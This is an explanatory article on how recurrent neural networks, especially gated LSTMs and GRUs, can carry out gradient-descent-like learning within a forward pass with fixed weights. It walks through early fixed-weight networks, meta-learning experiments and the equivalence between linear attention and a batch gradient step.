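# Gradient-like learning inside the forward pass of recurrent networks

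## Hidden states, weights and what counts as learning in a forward pass

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right outputs on example data. A recurrent neural network is built for sequences such as text, speech or sensor readings. It takes in one item per time step and carries a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next.

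A network's weights normally stay fixed after training. The hidden state still changes with every input, so the network can get better at a task while it reads examples of that task. Training nearly always uses gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Researchers have asked whether the improvement in the hidden state can also be a form of gradient descent, and whether trained networks actually learn this way.

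### Recurrence and gates

The plainest recurrent network updates its hidden state h by the rule

hₜ = φ(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

where xₜ is the input at step t, W, U and b are trained weights, and φ is a squashing curve such as tanh, which keeps every number between −1 and 1. The same W, U and b apply at every step. A forward pass is one run of the trained network over an input sequence, with those weights held fixed. In a simple network without recurrence, the pass is a single sweep from input to output, and the next input starts from nothing. A recurrent forward pass lasts as many steps as the sequence has items, so the state at step 100 can depend on all hundred of them. If the items are examples of a task, the state can hold a poor predictor after one example and a decent one after fifty, while the update rule stays the same throughout.

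In the plain rule, the old state and the new input meet only as terms of a sum. A gate is a signal that multiplies another signal, and so scales it, passes it or blocks it. The two classic gated designs are the long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), whose equations Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, set side by side. An LSTM keeps a second list of numbers, the cell state c:

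cₜ = f ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + g ⊙ c̃ₜ

hₜ = o ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and c̃ₜ is a candidate for new content. The forget gate f, the input gate g and the output gate o each take values between 0 and 1, which the network computes afresh at every step from the current input and the previous hidden state. With f at 1 and g at 0 the cell holds its content indefinitely; with f at 0 it drops it. A GRU has no separate cell and no output gate:

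hₜ = (1 − z) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + z ⊙ h̃ₜ

One update gate z sets the balance between the old state and the new candidate h̃ₜ, and a reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate.

Gates matter for inner learning because they multiply two quantities that both change during the forward pass, whereas an ordinary connection multiplies a changing signal by a fixed weight. Textbooks usually present gates differently, as a way to manage memory.

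### Learning with frozen weights

Whether any of this counts as learning depends partly on the definition. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that deployed models do not learn in the conventional machine-learning sense when they generate text, because their parameters stay frozen. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, use a broader definition from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell: an algorithm learns if "its performance at the task improves with experience". Their example is a biologist who has measured three insects of a new species, at 16, 12 and 15 cm, and wants to guess the length of the next. By this definition, a recurrent network has learned if its guess improves after it takes in those three lengths, wherever the improvement is stored. Here, "inner learning" means improvement of this kind that is stored in the state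 rather than in the trained weights. A recurrent network with random weights also changes its state at every input, but Binz and colleagues note that it is not strictly a learning algorithm, because more data does not improve its predictions.

The best-known phenomenon related to inner learning is in-context learning in large language models. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, put worked examples into the input text of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and gave it a new case to complete. Its accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA was 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. They described in-context learning as an inner loop within the forward pass, but left open whether the model learns a new task from scratch or recognises one from training. Trivia scores cannot settle this, because knowing the answer to one question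 rarely helps with another, and the examples may only have shown the model what format to use. GPT-3 is also a transformer, which can access its whole input through a mechanism called attention, whereas a recurrent network has to fit whatever it needs into a state of fixed size.

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) replaced language with a task that let them check whether a transformer was only recognising functions from its training. They drew a random linear function of 20 inputs, showed the transformer pairs (x, y) from it and asked for y at a new x. Much of the work on recurrent networks also uses this test, called in-context regression. The standard for comparison is least squares, which minimises the summed squared errors and recovers the function exactly once there are 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and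 0.0006 after 40. It was trained on 32 million random functions, but even the best match among them would have left an error of about 0.2, so stored functions cannot explain the result.

The ability came from the way Garg and colleagues trained the model. Every training sequence used a new function, so the model could lower its loss only by learning a procedure for working out the function from the examples. This is called meta-training, and it uses two loops. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020) describe a recurrent version in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*. The inner loop feeds in one task's examples one at a time, and only the state changes. The outer loop adds up the prediction losses from that run, adjusts the weights to lower the total, resets the state and starts again. At test time, only the inner loop runs.

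Kirsch and Schmidhuber also point out that a fully connected recurrent network with N units has about N² weights but only about N numbers in its state. This leaves a lot of room in the weights for encoding a learning procedure, and very little in the state for what the procedure learns. They argue that this encourages overfitting, where the weights often encode solutions to the training tasks instead of a general way to learn.

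### Two pairs and a query

A very small case of in-context regression makes the rest concrete. The network receives the pair (1, 2), then the pair (2, 3), and then the query x = 3 with no y. The predictor is y = wx, and w starts at 0. The loss is half the summed squared errors:

L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 3)²]

The pair (1, 2) requires w = 2 and the pair (2, 3) requires w = 1.5, so no w fits both. The gradient (the slope of the loss) is (w − 2)·1 + (2w − 3)·2 = 5w − 8, which equals −8 at w = 0. Gradient descent subtracts a fraction of the gradient from w, and that fraction is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, w goes from 0 to 0.8, the prediction for the query becomes 2.4, and the loss falls from 6.5 to 1.7.

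This is a batch step, a single gradient step computed from all the examples seen so far and starting from a fixed initial predictor. Online steps, taken after each pair in turn, lead to a slightly different w. Exact least squares finds the w where the slope of the loss is zero, which is w = 1.6, with a prediction of 4.8 and a loss of 0.1. Repeated batch steps would each halve the remaining distance to 1.6, moving w to 1.2, 1.4 and then 1.5. A Bayesian estimate, which combines the pairs with a prior expectation about w, gives another answer.

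In this example, a single batch step at a rate of 0.2 gives exactly 1.6, so we couldn't tell which procedure produced a prediction of 4.8. With many inputs, generally no single rate gives such an exact result, which is one reason serious tests use more dimensions.

Because w starts at 0, the initial prediction for each pair is 0 and the error is simply y. The whole batch step then comes down to 2×1 + 3×2 = 8, followed by 0.1 × 8 × 3 = 2.4. Any mechanism that performs it has to supply these parts:

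- a store, meaning some number in the state that persists from step to step and serves as w, or as the running total of 8 from which w follows;
- a write, which adds the product of error and input to the store for each pair;
- a read, which multiplies the stored w by the query.

Tian, Sushma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in the Recurrent State*, write the same computation as a recurrence. The state follows zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + (yₜ − w₀xₜ)xₜ, where w₀ is the initial predictor. For w₀ = 0, the prediction is (η/t)·zₜ·xₜ₊₁, where η is the learning rate. On the two pairs, z goes from 0 to 2 to 8. Their loss averages over the examples, so a learning rate of 0.2 in their formula matches 0.1 here. They call their design an explicit instance of mesa-optimization, meaning an optimiser that runs inside a trained model.

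### Why sums are not enough

Suppose a network can only add signals and scale them by fixed weights. After the two pairs and the query, its output must have the form

a₁x₁ + b₁y₁ + a₂x₂ + b₂y₂ + c·x + d

with every coefficient frozen at the end of training. Raise the query by one unit and the output changes by c, whatever the pairs were. But the change in the prediction per unit of query is exactly what w is, and w has to be 0.8 after the pairs above and −0.8 after the pairs (1, −2) and (2, −3). A sum therefore cannot do the read. It cannot do the write either. As x and y rise together from 0 to 1 to 2, their product goes 0, 1, 4, while a weighted sum can only climb in even steps.

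This argument rules out only purely linear networks, because networks without gates can still approximate multiplication with squashing activation functions. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* proves that four ordinary units with any smooth nonlinear activation function can do this to any desired accuracy.

That proof, from 2016, rests on the identity uv = ¼[(u + v)² − (u − v)²]. Near a point where it bends, a smooth curve is approximately a straight line plus a small squared term, and combining the four units cancels everything except the squares. The approximation holds only for small signals, so the weights must shrink the inputs and then magnify the result, and perfect accuracy would need infinitely large weights. A gate that multiplies directly avoids this problem. The difference also appears in training. When Zucchet and colleagues replaced the gates in their recurrent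 networks with a small ungated network of equal parameter count, the networks became significantly worse at imitating attention.

### Three claims and three strengths

A proof that the arithmetic fits inside a recurrent network says little about what any actual network does. Three claims need separate evidence:

1. A network can do this: some setting of the weights makes the forward pass carry out a gradient step.
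2. Training finds it: meta-training on suitable tasks arrives at such a setting.
3. Models trained on ordinary data do it, although nobody trained them on rows of (x, y) pairs.

The separation follows Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), who objected in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that transformer researchers had used evidence for the weaker claims to support claims about real language models. In one check, they compared a well-known set of hand-built transformer weights that performs a gradient step with the weights of the language model LLaMA-7B. At LLaMA-7B's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the hand-built matrices would have to be zero, but the real matrices are far denser. The hand-built weights are therefore no evidence that LLaMA performs gradient descent, although it still could, since many different weight settings can compute the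 same function.

Training can also find a solution that falls far short of what a network can do. *On the Importance of Gating* (Tong, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) studies a lookup task with P fixed points, each with a permanent label of +1 or −1. Each training sequence shows some of the points with their labels, each flipped with probability ε, and the network has to give the label that one of those points had in that sequence. Memorising the permanent labels in the weights usually gives the right answer, but looking up the label in the sequence always does.

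The model was a simplified recurrent layer with a decay gate, in which a fraction α of an example survives until the query arrives. At the start of training, memorising grows faster than lookup whenever α is below roughly √((1 − 2ε)/P). With P = 100 points and a fraction ε = 0.1 of labels flipped, the threshold is about 0.09. The model does eventually learn lookup, but the time this takes grows roughly as 1/α, and α shrinks exponentially with the distance between example and query. Training could therefore take impractically long to reach the better solution, even though the network can represent it. Lookup is simpler than regression, but there is no obvious reason why regression would avoid the same delay.

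"Gradient-like" also has three senses, from strongest to weakest. In the exact sense, the network's output equals that of a gradient step for every input, including the 2.4 on the two pairs. In the approximate sense, its updates or predictions stay close to those of gradient descent over the tested range. In the error-driven sense, errors change the state and predictions improve, whatever the mechanism.

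The error-driven sense of learning is very broad. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) proved in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* that practically any rule that lowers a loss in small enough steps can be rewritten as natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix that can stretch it and turn it by less than 90 degrees. Each such step makes an acute angle with the downhill direction, so there is always a suitable matrix that maps the downhill direction onto the step. With a single weight, every w between 0 and 3.2 has a lower loss on the two pairs than w = 0 and lies in the downhill direction from it, so even a rule that picked w = 3 arbitrarily would move in the same direction as gradient descent.

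Shoji and colleagues offer a graded measure for the case of many weights. If ψ is the angle between the update and the downhill direction, the similarity is (1 − |sin ψ|)/(1 + |sin ψ|), which is 1 for a perfect match, one third at 30 degrees and close to 0 near a right angle. Even a high score describes only the direction of an update, not the computation that produced it. Kirsch and Schmidhuber meta-trained LSTMs from scratch, giving them their prediction error at every step. The LSTMs went on to learn image datasets they had not seen before, but the two researchers judged that they did so by fast association, in a way qualitatively different from gradient descent.

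## Early recurrent networks that learn with fixed weights

The idea that a network can learn without changing its weights is thirty years older than GPT-3. Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, proved that a recurrent network with fixed weights can approximate a learning algorithm that would normally change them. The theorem covers most of the networks and learning rules in use at the time. As a demonstration, they converted a network that learns by backpropagation (the standard way of computing gradients, which passes errors backwards from the output through each layer) into one whose weights never change. Cotter and Conwell (1991), in *Learning algorithms and fixed dynamics*, concluded that physiologists may have to measure fixed parameters throughout a biological network to understand how it learns.

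### Wiring one adaptable connection

The conversion is easiest to follow for a single connection. *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001) breaks it into four steps, omitting some timing details.

1. An ordinary connection multiplies its input x by a weight w. A learning rule outside the network computes the new weight as w_new = f(x, o, δ, w_old), where o is the output and δ is an error signal.
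2. The rule f is only a function, so a second network can approximate it. This network needs a loop, because f takes the old weight as an input. The value w_new travels round the loop and arrives as w_old at the next step.
3. Because the weight is now a signal, a product unit has to replace the ordinary connection. It outputs w·x.
4. If the design doesn't allow product units, a small network of ordinary units can approximate the product.

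After this conversion, w is a virtual weight, a predictor parameter held in the activity of neurons rather than in the strength of a connection. The real weights encode the rule f and stay fixed. The loop stores w, the network that computes f writes it, and the product unit reads it.

Suppose f is an online gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1, so that w_new = w_old + 0.1·δ·x, where δ is the target minus the output. The first pair from the earlier example, (1, 2), raises the signal in the loop from 0 to 0.2. The second pair, (2, 3), gives an output of 0.4 and an error of 2.6, which raises the signal to 0.72. For the query x = 3, the network outputs 2.16, compared with 2.4 from the batch step.

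Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999), in *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, built four networks that learn with fixed weights, all using units that multiply signals. Two had standard backpropagation wired into their connections. The other two used a more efficient rule, also based on gradient descent, which the team found by varying the wiring. All four learned functions from both Boolean and continuous sets. They learned continually during normal operation, with no separate training phase.

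Most connections tolerated disturbance well, but the recurrent connections that stored information had to be accurate to within 0.5%, because their errors compound at each step. A loop with a weight of 0.995 instead of 1 retains only 61% of its signal after 100 steps, and one with a weight of 1.005 inflates the signal by 65%. The resources the networks needed also grew roughly in proportion to the number of synapses, since every virtual weight needs its own loop and copy of the rule.

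These networks prove the first of the three claims, that a recurrent network can carry out gradient descent in its activity. Because people designed the wiring, the networks don't show whether training would ever find it.

### From wiring to training

Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, let training determine the learning rule. The title refers to gradient descent in the outer loop, and they did not claim that the inner procedure would also be gradient descent.

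They started from the view that any recurrent network with random weights is a learning machine, though a very bad one. Its error changes smoothly with its weights, so ordinary training can improve the procedure those weights encode. To do this, earlier researchers had used genetic algorithms, which try many variants and keep the best, but that takes too much computation for networks with many weights.

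Only the training data was special. The function changed with each sequence, as meta-training requires. At step j the network received the new input x(j) and the previous correct answer y(j−1), and had to output y(j). It couldn't receive y(j) as an input, because it would have copied the answer.

The first test used 14 of the 16 Boolean functions with two inputs, leaving out XOR and its negation. Hochreiter and colleagues tried three kinds of network:

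- an Elman network, a simple early recurrent design, with 15 hidden units, which failed after 5,000 passes through the training data;
- a fully recurrent network without gates, which failed under two different training methods, once with 20 hidden units and once with 10;
- an LSTM with six memory cells and six ordinary units, which succeeded after 1,000 passes.

The LSTM's mean squared error on test data was 0.038. The ungated network with 10 units reached 0.21, hardly better than the 0.25 from always guessing 0.5.

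The comparison is less decisive than it looks, partly because the networks were tiny. In one of the two failed runs of the fully recurrent network, the training method also propagated errors back only two time steps, which makes it very hard for a network to learn to store anything for longer. By 2024, researchers had observed in-context learning in ungated recurrent networks too.

Still, there was a good theoretical reason to expect the LSTM to do better. All the examples in a sequence carry equal information about the function, so an example's position shouldn't affect how much the final output depends on it. But an early example reaches the final output only through a chain of state updates, and its influence is multiplied by the derivative of each one. If each update shrinks that influence by a tenth, only about 0.5% remains after 50 steps. Hochreiter and colleagues therefore looked for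 an update that preserves volume in the state space, which means its derivative matrix has a determinant of absolute value 1.

The LSTM of 2001 comes close to this. It had no forget gate, so each memory cell kept its content through a loop with a weight of exactly 1. The hand-wired networks had needed their loop weight to be within 0.5% of that value. In the companion paper, Younger and colleagues name the input gates as the other necessary feature, because they keep unwanted information out of the cell.

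The LSTM then moved on to harder families. The semi-linear functions have the form ½(1 + tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃)), with each w between −1 and 1. The quadratic functions have two inputs and six random coefficients, with outputs scaled to lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Hochreiter and colleagues report these results:

| Function family | Examples per function in training | Mean squared error on test data | Examples needed to learn a function |
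|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Boolean functions | 64 | 0.038 | 6 |
| All 16 Boolean functions | 256 | 0.0058 | 6 |
| Semi-linear | 64 | 0.0008 | 10 |
| Semi-linear | 1,000 | 0.0025 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 100, later 1,000 | 0.00068 | 35 |

The test errors are averages over whole sequences, including the bad guesses at the start, which affect the average less in longer sequences. This explains why the error was lower for 16 Boolean functions than for 14. Length had a different effect in the semi-linear rows. With 1,000 examples per function, the first few errors contributed less to the total loss, and training produced a procedure that learned more slowly.

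The quadratic network was the largest, with a second hidden layer of 40 units and 5,373 weights in all. An error of 0.00068 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.026, on outputs that span 0.6. Hochreiter and colleagues knew of no iterative learning algorithm with comparable performance. Even after training on 128 quadratic functions, the network needed 35 examples, which is fast compared with training a network from scratch but slower than the best procedure for the task. A quadratic function has six unknown coefficients, so a least-squares fit to the right six terms needs only six noise-free examples.

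### What the trained networks stored

Younger and colleagues examined the memory cells to see how the learned procedures worked. The cells held a different four-digit binary code for each of the 16 Boolean functions. This network had probably seen all of them during training, and it had learned to identify which one it was given, a task that does not require a gradient.

The semi-linear network stored three continuous values, matching the three parameters of its functions. The quadratic network also stored continuous values, along with a signal that fell roughly as one over the step number. Younger and colleagues believed the network used this signal to give early errors more influence and so speed up learning.

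A shrinking signal like this is consistent with an error-driven rule. At step t, a running average moves 1/t of the way towards the new number, and many online gradient methods reduce their learning rate similarly. But the signal is equally consistent with other procedures, including a Bayesian estimate that becomes more certain with each example. Younger and colleagues did not compare the network's updates with those of any known algorithm, and they warned that extracting rules from a recurrent network's weights is very difficult. The experiments therefore show that training can produce inner learning, but not whether that learning was gradient descent.

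In *Adaptive behavior with fixed weights in RNN*, Prokhorov, Feldkamp and Tyukin (2002) reviewed this line of work and argued that adaptation with fixed weights is a natural consequence of prior training. Later work applied the design to reinforcement learning, where recurrent agents adapt to rewards with frozen weights.

### What universality proofs leave open

Later theory went much further than Cotter and Conwell in showing what recurrent networks can represent. In *Universal In-Context Approximation By Prompting Fully Recurrent Models*, Petrov, Lamb and colleagues (2024) proved that a single recurrent network with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain if it receives the right input sequence. They wrote a small programming language whose programs compile into the weights of plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, GRUs and newer linear designs.

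Their program for continuous functions is a lookup table. It divides the input space into a grid and reads one item per cell. Each item gives the cell's position, size and the function's value at its centre. The network stores the query first. As it reads each item, it checks whether the query lies in that cell and, if so, adds the cell's value to its output. A second program does the same for text, comparing the query with a list of keys and copying out the matching value.

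Neither program learns in the sense of inferring a function from a few examples. The input has to supply the answer for every cell, which means 10,000 items for a function of two variables on a grid with steps of 0.01. With entries only for the cells around x = 1 and x = 2, such a program would output 0 for the query x = 3. The query also has to come before the data, because a state of fixed size couldn't hold an arbitrarily fine table. In in-context regression, the examples come first, so the network must compress them before it receives the query.

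The compiled networks provide some evidence about gates. Without multiplication, the programs' if-then operations rely on some signals being exactly zero. The ungated text program gave the right answers in exact symbolic arithmetic, but rounding errors alone made most of its outputs wrong. The versions with multiplicative gates were also the most robust when Petrov and colleagues added noise to the weights. They conclude that training is more likely to produce such abilities in gated networks, but say their theory cannot show whether any given model has them.

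*Meta-Learning and Universality* (Finn and Levine, 2017) compared the expressive power of recurrent learners with that of model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which has gradient descent built in. MAML meta-trains only the starting weights θ of a network. For a new task it takes one or a few gradient steps, θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), and then predicts with θ′. A sufficiently large recurrent network can represent any function of the examples and the query, so it is at least as expressive as MAML. Surprisingly, MAML is nearly as expressive in return. After a single gradient step, a deep enough network can approximate any continuous function of the examples and the query, as long as the order of the examples doesn't matter.

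The proof uses the gradient to carry information. The first layers sort inputs into cells, much like the grid above. A stack of linear layers then lets one gradient step write each label y into a slot that identifies the cells of both the example and the query. The last layers turn the contents of the slots into whatever output the chosen procedure requires. This works even if the gradient points in a direction that makes the predictions worse, as long as the label can be recovered from the gradient of the loss. Squared error meets this condition, but absolute error does not because its gradient gives only the sign of the error.

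One gradient step on an arbitrary deep network can imitate nearly any procedure, so "learns by a gradient step" means almost nothing unless the predictor and loss are specified. For the predictor y = wx with squared error, a batch step at a rate of 0.1 must produce 2.4 on the two pairs, and most procedures fail that test.

Learners with equal expressive power also behaved differently after training. In Finn and Levine's experiments, MAML and two other learners that take in the examples directly did about equally well on new tasks of the kind they had trained on. In one task, they had to fit a sine wave from five points, with amplitudes up to 5 in training. MAML's predictions lost less accuracy than the others' when the amplitudes rose to between 5 and 10, and also when handwritten characters were stretched and slanted in another task. These results are weak evidence about plain LSTMs because,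 although Finn and Levine call the other two learners recurrent, one of them, SNAIL, consisted of convolutions and attention, and the other, MetaNet, had a different design.

### Plain LSTMs as few-shot learners

Huisman, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested plain LSTMs in *Are LSTMs good few-shot learners?*, more than twenty years after the first experiments. On sine waves, the LSTM had a lower mean squared error than MAML with five points (0.04 against 0.18) and with ten (0.010 against 0.033). MAML was slightly ahead with 20 points (0.005 against 0.007).

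The LSTM did less well on images. In these tests, the network is given one or five labelled images from each of five new classes and has to classify more images from those classes, so guessing scores 20%. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, the LSTM scored 72.6% with one image per class and MAML scored 84.1%. On miniImageNet, a set of small photographs, the LSTM did about as well as guessing, with 20.2% for one image per class and 19.4% for five, even though it had 56 million weights and MAML had only 121,000.

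Huisman and colleagues suspected two causes. The first is that an LSTM reads its examples in order, although the order means nothing. Their remedy was to process every example separately from the same starting state and then average the resulting states:

sₜ₊₁ = (1/M) Σᵢ m(xᵢ, yᵢ; sₜ)

where M is the number of examples and m is the LSTM's update. A batch gradient step has the same form, since it averages one contribution per example. On Omniglot the averaging raised accuracy and made training much more reliable, whereas some runs of the sequential LSTM never got beyond guessing. But the scores above already include this change, so sensitivity to order can't explain the failure on photographs. Nor is it fatal in itself, because online gradient descent has it too: taking the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3) in reverse order gives w = 0.74 instead of 0.72.

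The second suspected cause is that the same layers and hidden state have to both represent the current image and run the learning procedure, although a good representation may be simple while a good learning procedure is complicated. Huisman and colleagues separated the two in a design they called the Outer Product LSTM. A matrix H in the state acts as the weights of a second network, which makes the predictions. The LSTM receives the predictions and the correct labels and outputs a vector h. The design multiplies h with the second network's input a to form the matrix haᵀ, scales it, averages it over the examples and adds it to H. If h equals the negative error gradient at the layer with weights H, the update is a gradient step apart from its scaling.

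| Test | MAML | Plain LSTM with averaging | Outer Product LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves, 5 points (squared error) | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Sine waves, 20 points (squared error) | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Omniglot, 1 image per class | 84.1% | 72.6% | 84.3% |
| Omniglot, 5 images per class | 93.5% | 84.8% | 91.8% |
| miniImageNet, 1 image per class | 48.6% | 20.2% | 51.9% |
| miniImageNet, 5 images per class | 63.0% | 19.4% | 67.9% |

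The new design also generalized better to a different kind of image. After training on miniImageNet, it classified bird species from five images per class with 58.5% accuracy, compared with 53.6% for MAML and 20.0% for the plain LSTM.

These results come from small networks, using at most two days of computing on one graphics card, and the team tuned the competing methods less thoroughly on the image tasks. They don't establish a limit on what recurrent networks can learn. A plain LSTM can represent the successful procedure in principle, so Huisman and colleagues attribute its failure to the difficulty of finding that procedure by training. Overfitting is a separate problem, which researchers later encountered when they meta-trained standard recurrent learners on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

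Huisman and colleagues also checked whether their design had learned gradient descent. Early in meta-training, its updates quickly became similar in direction to gradient steps. The similarity then declined before slowly rising again. Over the same period, the updates grew more similar to those of a prototype classifier, which averages the examples of each class and assigns a new image to the nearest average. The design can represent both procedures, and the learned rule may well be a mixture of the two.

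## How a gated recurrent layer can take one gradient step

Research on transformers gave clearer evidence that training can produce gradient descent in a forward pass than work on the early fixed-weight networks did. A simplified form of transformer attention can perform one step of batch gradient descent on a linear regression problem. The same computation can run as a recurrence, so a gated recurrent network can perform it too.

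### Attention as a batch step

Consider a linear predictor y = Wx, where x and y can now have several entries each and W is a matrix. A batch step on the summed squared error, starting from an initial predictor W₀, gives

W₁ = W₀ + η Σᵢ (yᵢ − W₀xᵢ)xᵢᵀ

where η is the learning rate. Each term of the sum is an outer product, a matrix that contains every entry of the error multiplied by every entry of the input. If the initial predictor is zero, the error on each example is simply yᵢ, and the prediction for a query x is

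ŷ = W₁x = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀx

Attention computes a sum of the same shape. It uses three trained matrices to turn each item in a sequence into a key k, a value v and a query q. The output for the current item is a sum of values, each weighted by how well its key matches the current query. Standard transformers first put these match scores through a softmax function, which converts them into positive fractions that add up to 1. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores:

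output = Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢᵀq)

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) gives weights that make the two formulas identical. Each item joins a pair (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the query's item has a zero in place of its unknown y. The key and query matrices pick out x, the value matrix picks out y, and a final factor supplies the learning rate. For any examples and any query, the layer's output then equals the prediction after one batch gradient step from W₀ = 0. The construction also works for a nonzero W₀ if the value matrix computes the error on each example and the layer leaves the query out of the sum, because the zero in place of its y would add a false error.

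There are two ways to evaluate the sum. Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3) again, with the query x = 3. A transformer compares the query with each example, which gives 2 × (1 × 3) + 3 × (2 × 3) = 24. A recurrence adds up the products first and gets (2 × 1 + 3 × 2) × 3 = 24. At a learning rate of 0.1, both predict 2.4, like the batch step. The recurrent version only has to keep one matrix S, which it updates at every step:

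Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

S acts as the weights of a small linear network that processes the query, so its entries are fast weights. This shortcut doesn't work with softmax, which requires each example's score separately.

The product that the layer adds to S doesn't depend on S, so it is the same whether or not the current predictor already fits the example. A Hebbian rule, which strengthens the link between signals that occur together, would store the same sum. This sum equals a gradient step only because the error of a zero predictor is the target itself. A second step would require the errors that remain after the first, which a single layer of this kind cannot compute.

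### Why training finds this step

To test whether training produces these weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random linear functions with 10 inputs and one output, giving it 10 noise-free examples of each. They compared the layer with one gradient step from zero weights, using the learning rate that worked best over 10,000 tasks. The layer reached the same loss as the gradient step, and its implied predictors pointed in almost exactly the same direction as those from the step.

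The trained weights also matched the hand-built ones. After correcting for a scale factor that does not affect the output, the team averaged the two sets of weights, and the loss stayed the same. When the team doubled the range of the inputs, the layer's error rose along with that of the gradient step, because a learning rate tuned for small inputs overshoots on large ones.

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves that a single linear attention layer can't do better than one gradient step. In the paper's setting, the inputs and the true weights are independent standard normal numbers, and the targets may contain noise. The best predictor is then ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The layer's average loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between its predictor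 and the ridge predictor. The layer can't bring that distance to zero, because ridge regression has to invert a matrix built from the inputs, and the layer can only multiply and add. The closest it can get is η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, with one particular learning rate η.

Training therefore finds a gradient step partly because the layer can't express anything better. Mahankali and colleagues also considered targets from a random nonlinear network, and the best single layer still performed a gradient step for linear regression. The input distribution mattered more, because when inputs are correlated or have unequal variances, the best layer multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix that corrects for this.

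Deeper models moved away from plain gradient descent. The transformers that von Oswald and colleagues trained with two and five linear attention layers did better than two and five ordinary gradient steps. They closely matched a variant that the team named GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step:

xⱼ ← (I − γXXᵀ)xⱼ

Here X contains all the example inputs and γ is a tuned number. The transformation shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, so a single learning rate works better across all directions.

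The equivalence also depends on each x arriving together with its y. When the team supplied them as separate items, a two-layer transformer matched one gradient step instead of two, apparently because the first layer was copying each y next to its x. Linear attention didn't learn to do this copying in the team's experiments, so they had to put the softmax back in the first layer. They expected their results on linear attention to explain only a limited part of in-context learning in transformers.

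### Building the step from gates

Zucchet and colleagues showed that a recurrent layer can reproduce linear attention exactly if it has gates before and after its recurrence. With uₜ as the current item, their layer computes

hₜ = λ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (A uₜ) ⊙ (B uₜ)

outputₜ = D[(E hₜ) ⊙ (F hₜ)]

A, B, D, E and F are trained matrices, and λ is a list of trained decay factors, one per hidden unit. These gates are simpler than an LSTM's because they multiply two weighted sums directly, without first squeezing either into the range from 0 to 1.

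The construction divides the work as follows:

- The input gating, (A uₜ) ⊙ (B uₜ), multiplies entries of the value by entries of the key.
- Hidden units with a decay factor of 1 never lose anything, so they add up these products over the whole sequence.
- Hidden units with a decay factor of 0 forget everything at each step, so they hold only the current query. To let the query through the input gating unchanged, the design appends a constant 1 to each item and uses it as the other factor.
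- The output gating multiplies each running total by the matching entry of the query, and D sums the results.

One unit of each kind is enough for the two pairs. The memory unit receives x·y, the query unit receives x, and D supplies the learning rate of 0.1.

| Item (x, y) | Added to memory unit | Memory unit | Query unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| (2, 3) | 6 | 8 | 2 | 1.6 |
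| (3, 0) | 0 | 8 | 3 | 2.4 |

Only the last output counts as a prediction. The query leaves the memory unit unchanged because the zero in place of y makes the product zero.

The general recipe is much larger. For items with d entries, it uses d² memory units, one for each pair of a value entry and a key entry, and d query units. If the value matrix is invertible, one can rewrite the attention layer so that keys and values are equal. The stored matrix is then symmetric, so half of its off-diagonal entries are redundant, and d(d+1)/2 memory units plus d query units are enough.

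The number of parameters is a bigger problem, since it grows as d⁴. The output gating needs two matrices, each mapping all d² + d hidden units to d² outputs. For d = 100, these matrices have about 202 million entries in total, nearly all of them zero, compared with 30,000 parameters in the attention layer they imitate. Zucchet and colleagues reduce the growth to d³ by letting the query multiply the memory units without first passing through the hidden state. Tian and colleagues later found a smaller parameterisation that uses a short window of recent inputs.

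Fewer units are also enough when the attention matrices have low rank, meaning that they use only some of the directions in the input. The number of units is then r(s + 1), where r is the rank of the combined key and query matrices and s is the rank of the value matrix. This applies to regression because the keys and queries use only x and the values use only y. For the two pairs, both ranks are 1, which gives the two units in the table instead of the six in the general recipe.

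Zucchet and colleagues suggest that circuits of neurons which scale one another's responses might do something similar in the brain.

### Why an LSTM can do it and a GRU cannot

A single LSTM layer has the parts needed for one gradient step. The candidate c̃ can carry the key and the input gate g the value, so their product is what the cell needs to store. A large bias holds the forget gate at 1, so the cell adds up these products without loss. The output gate o carries the query and multiplies it by the cell's content. The LSTM needs no separate query units because its output gate receives the current item directly.

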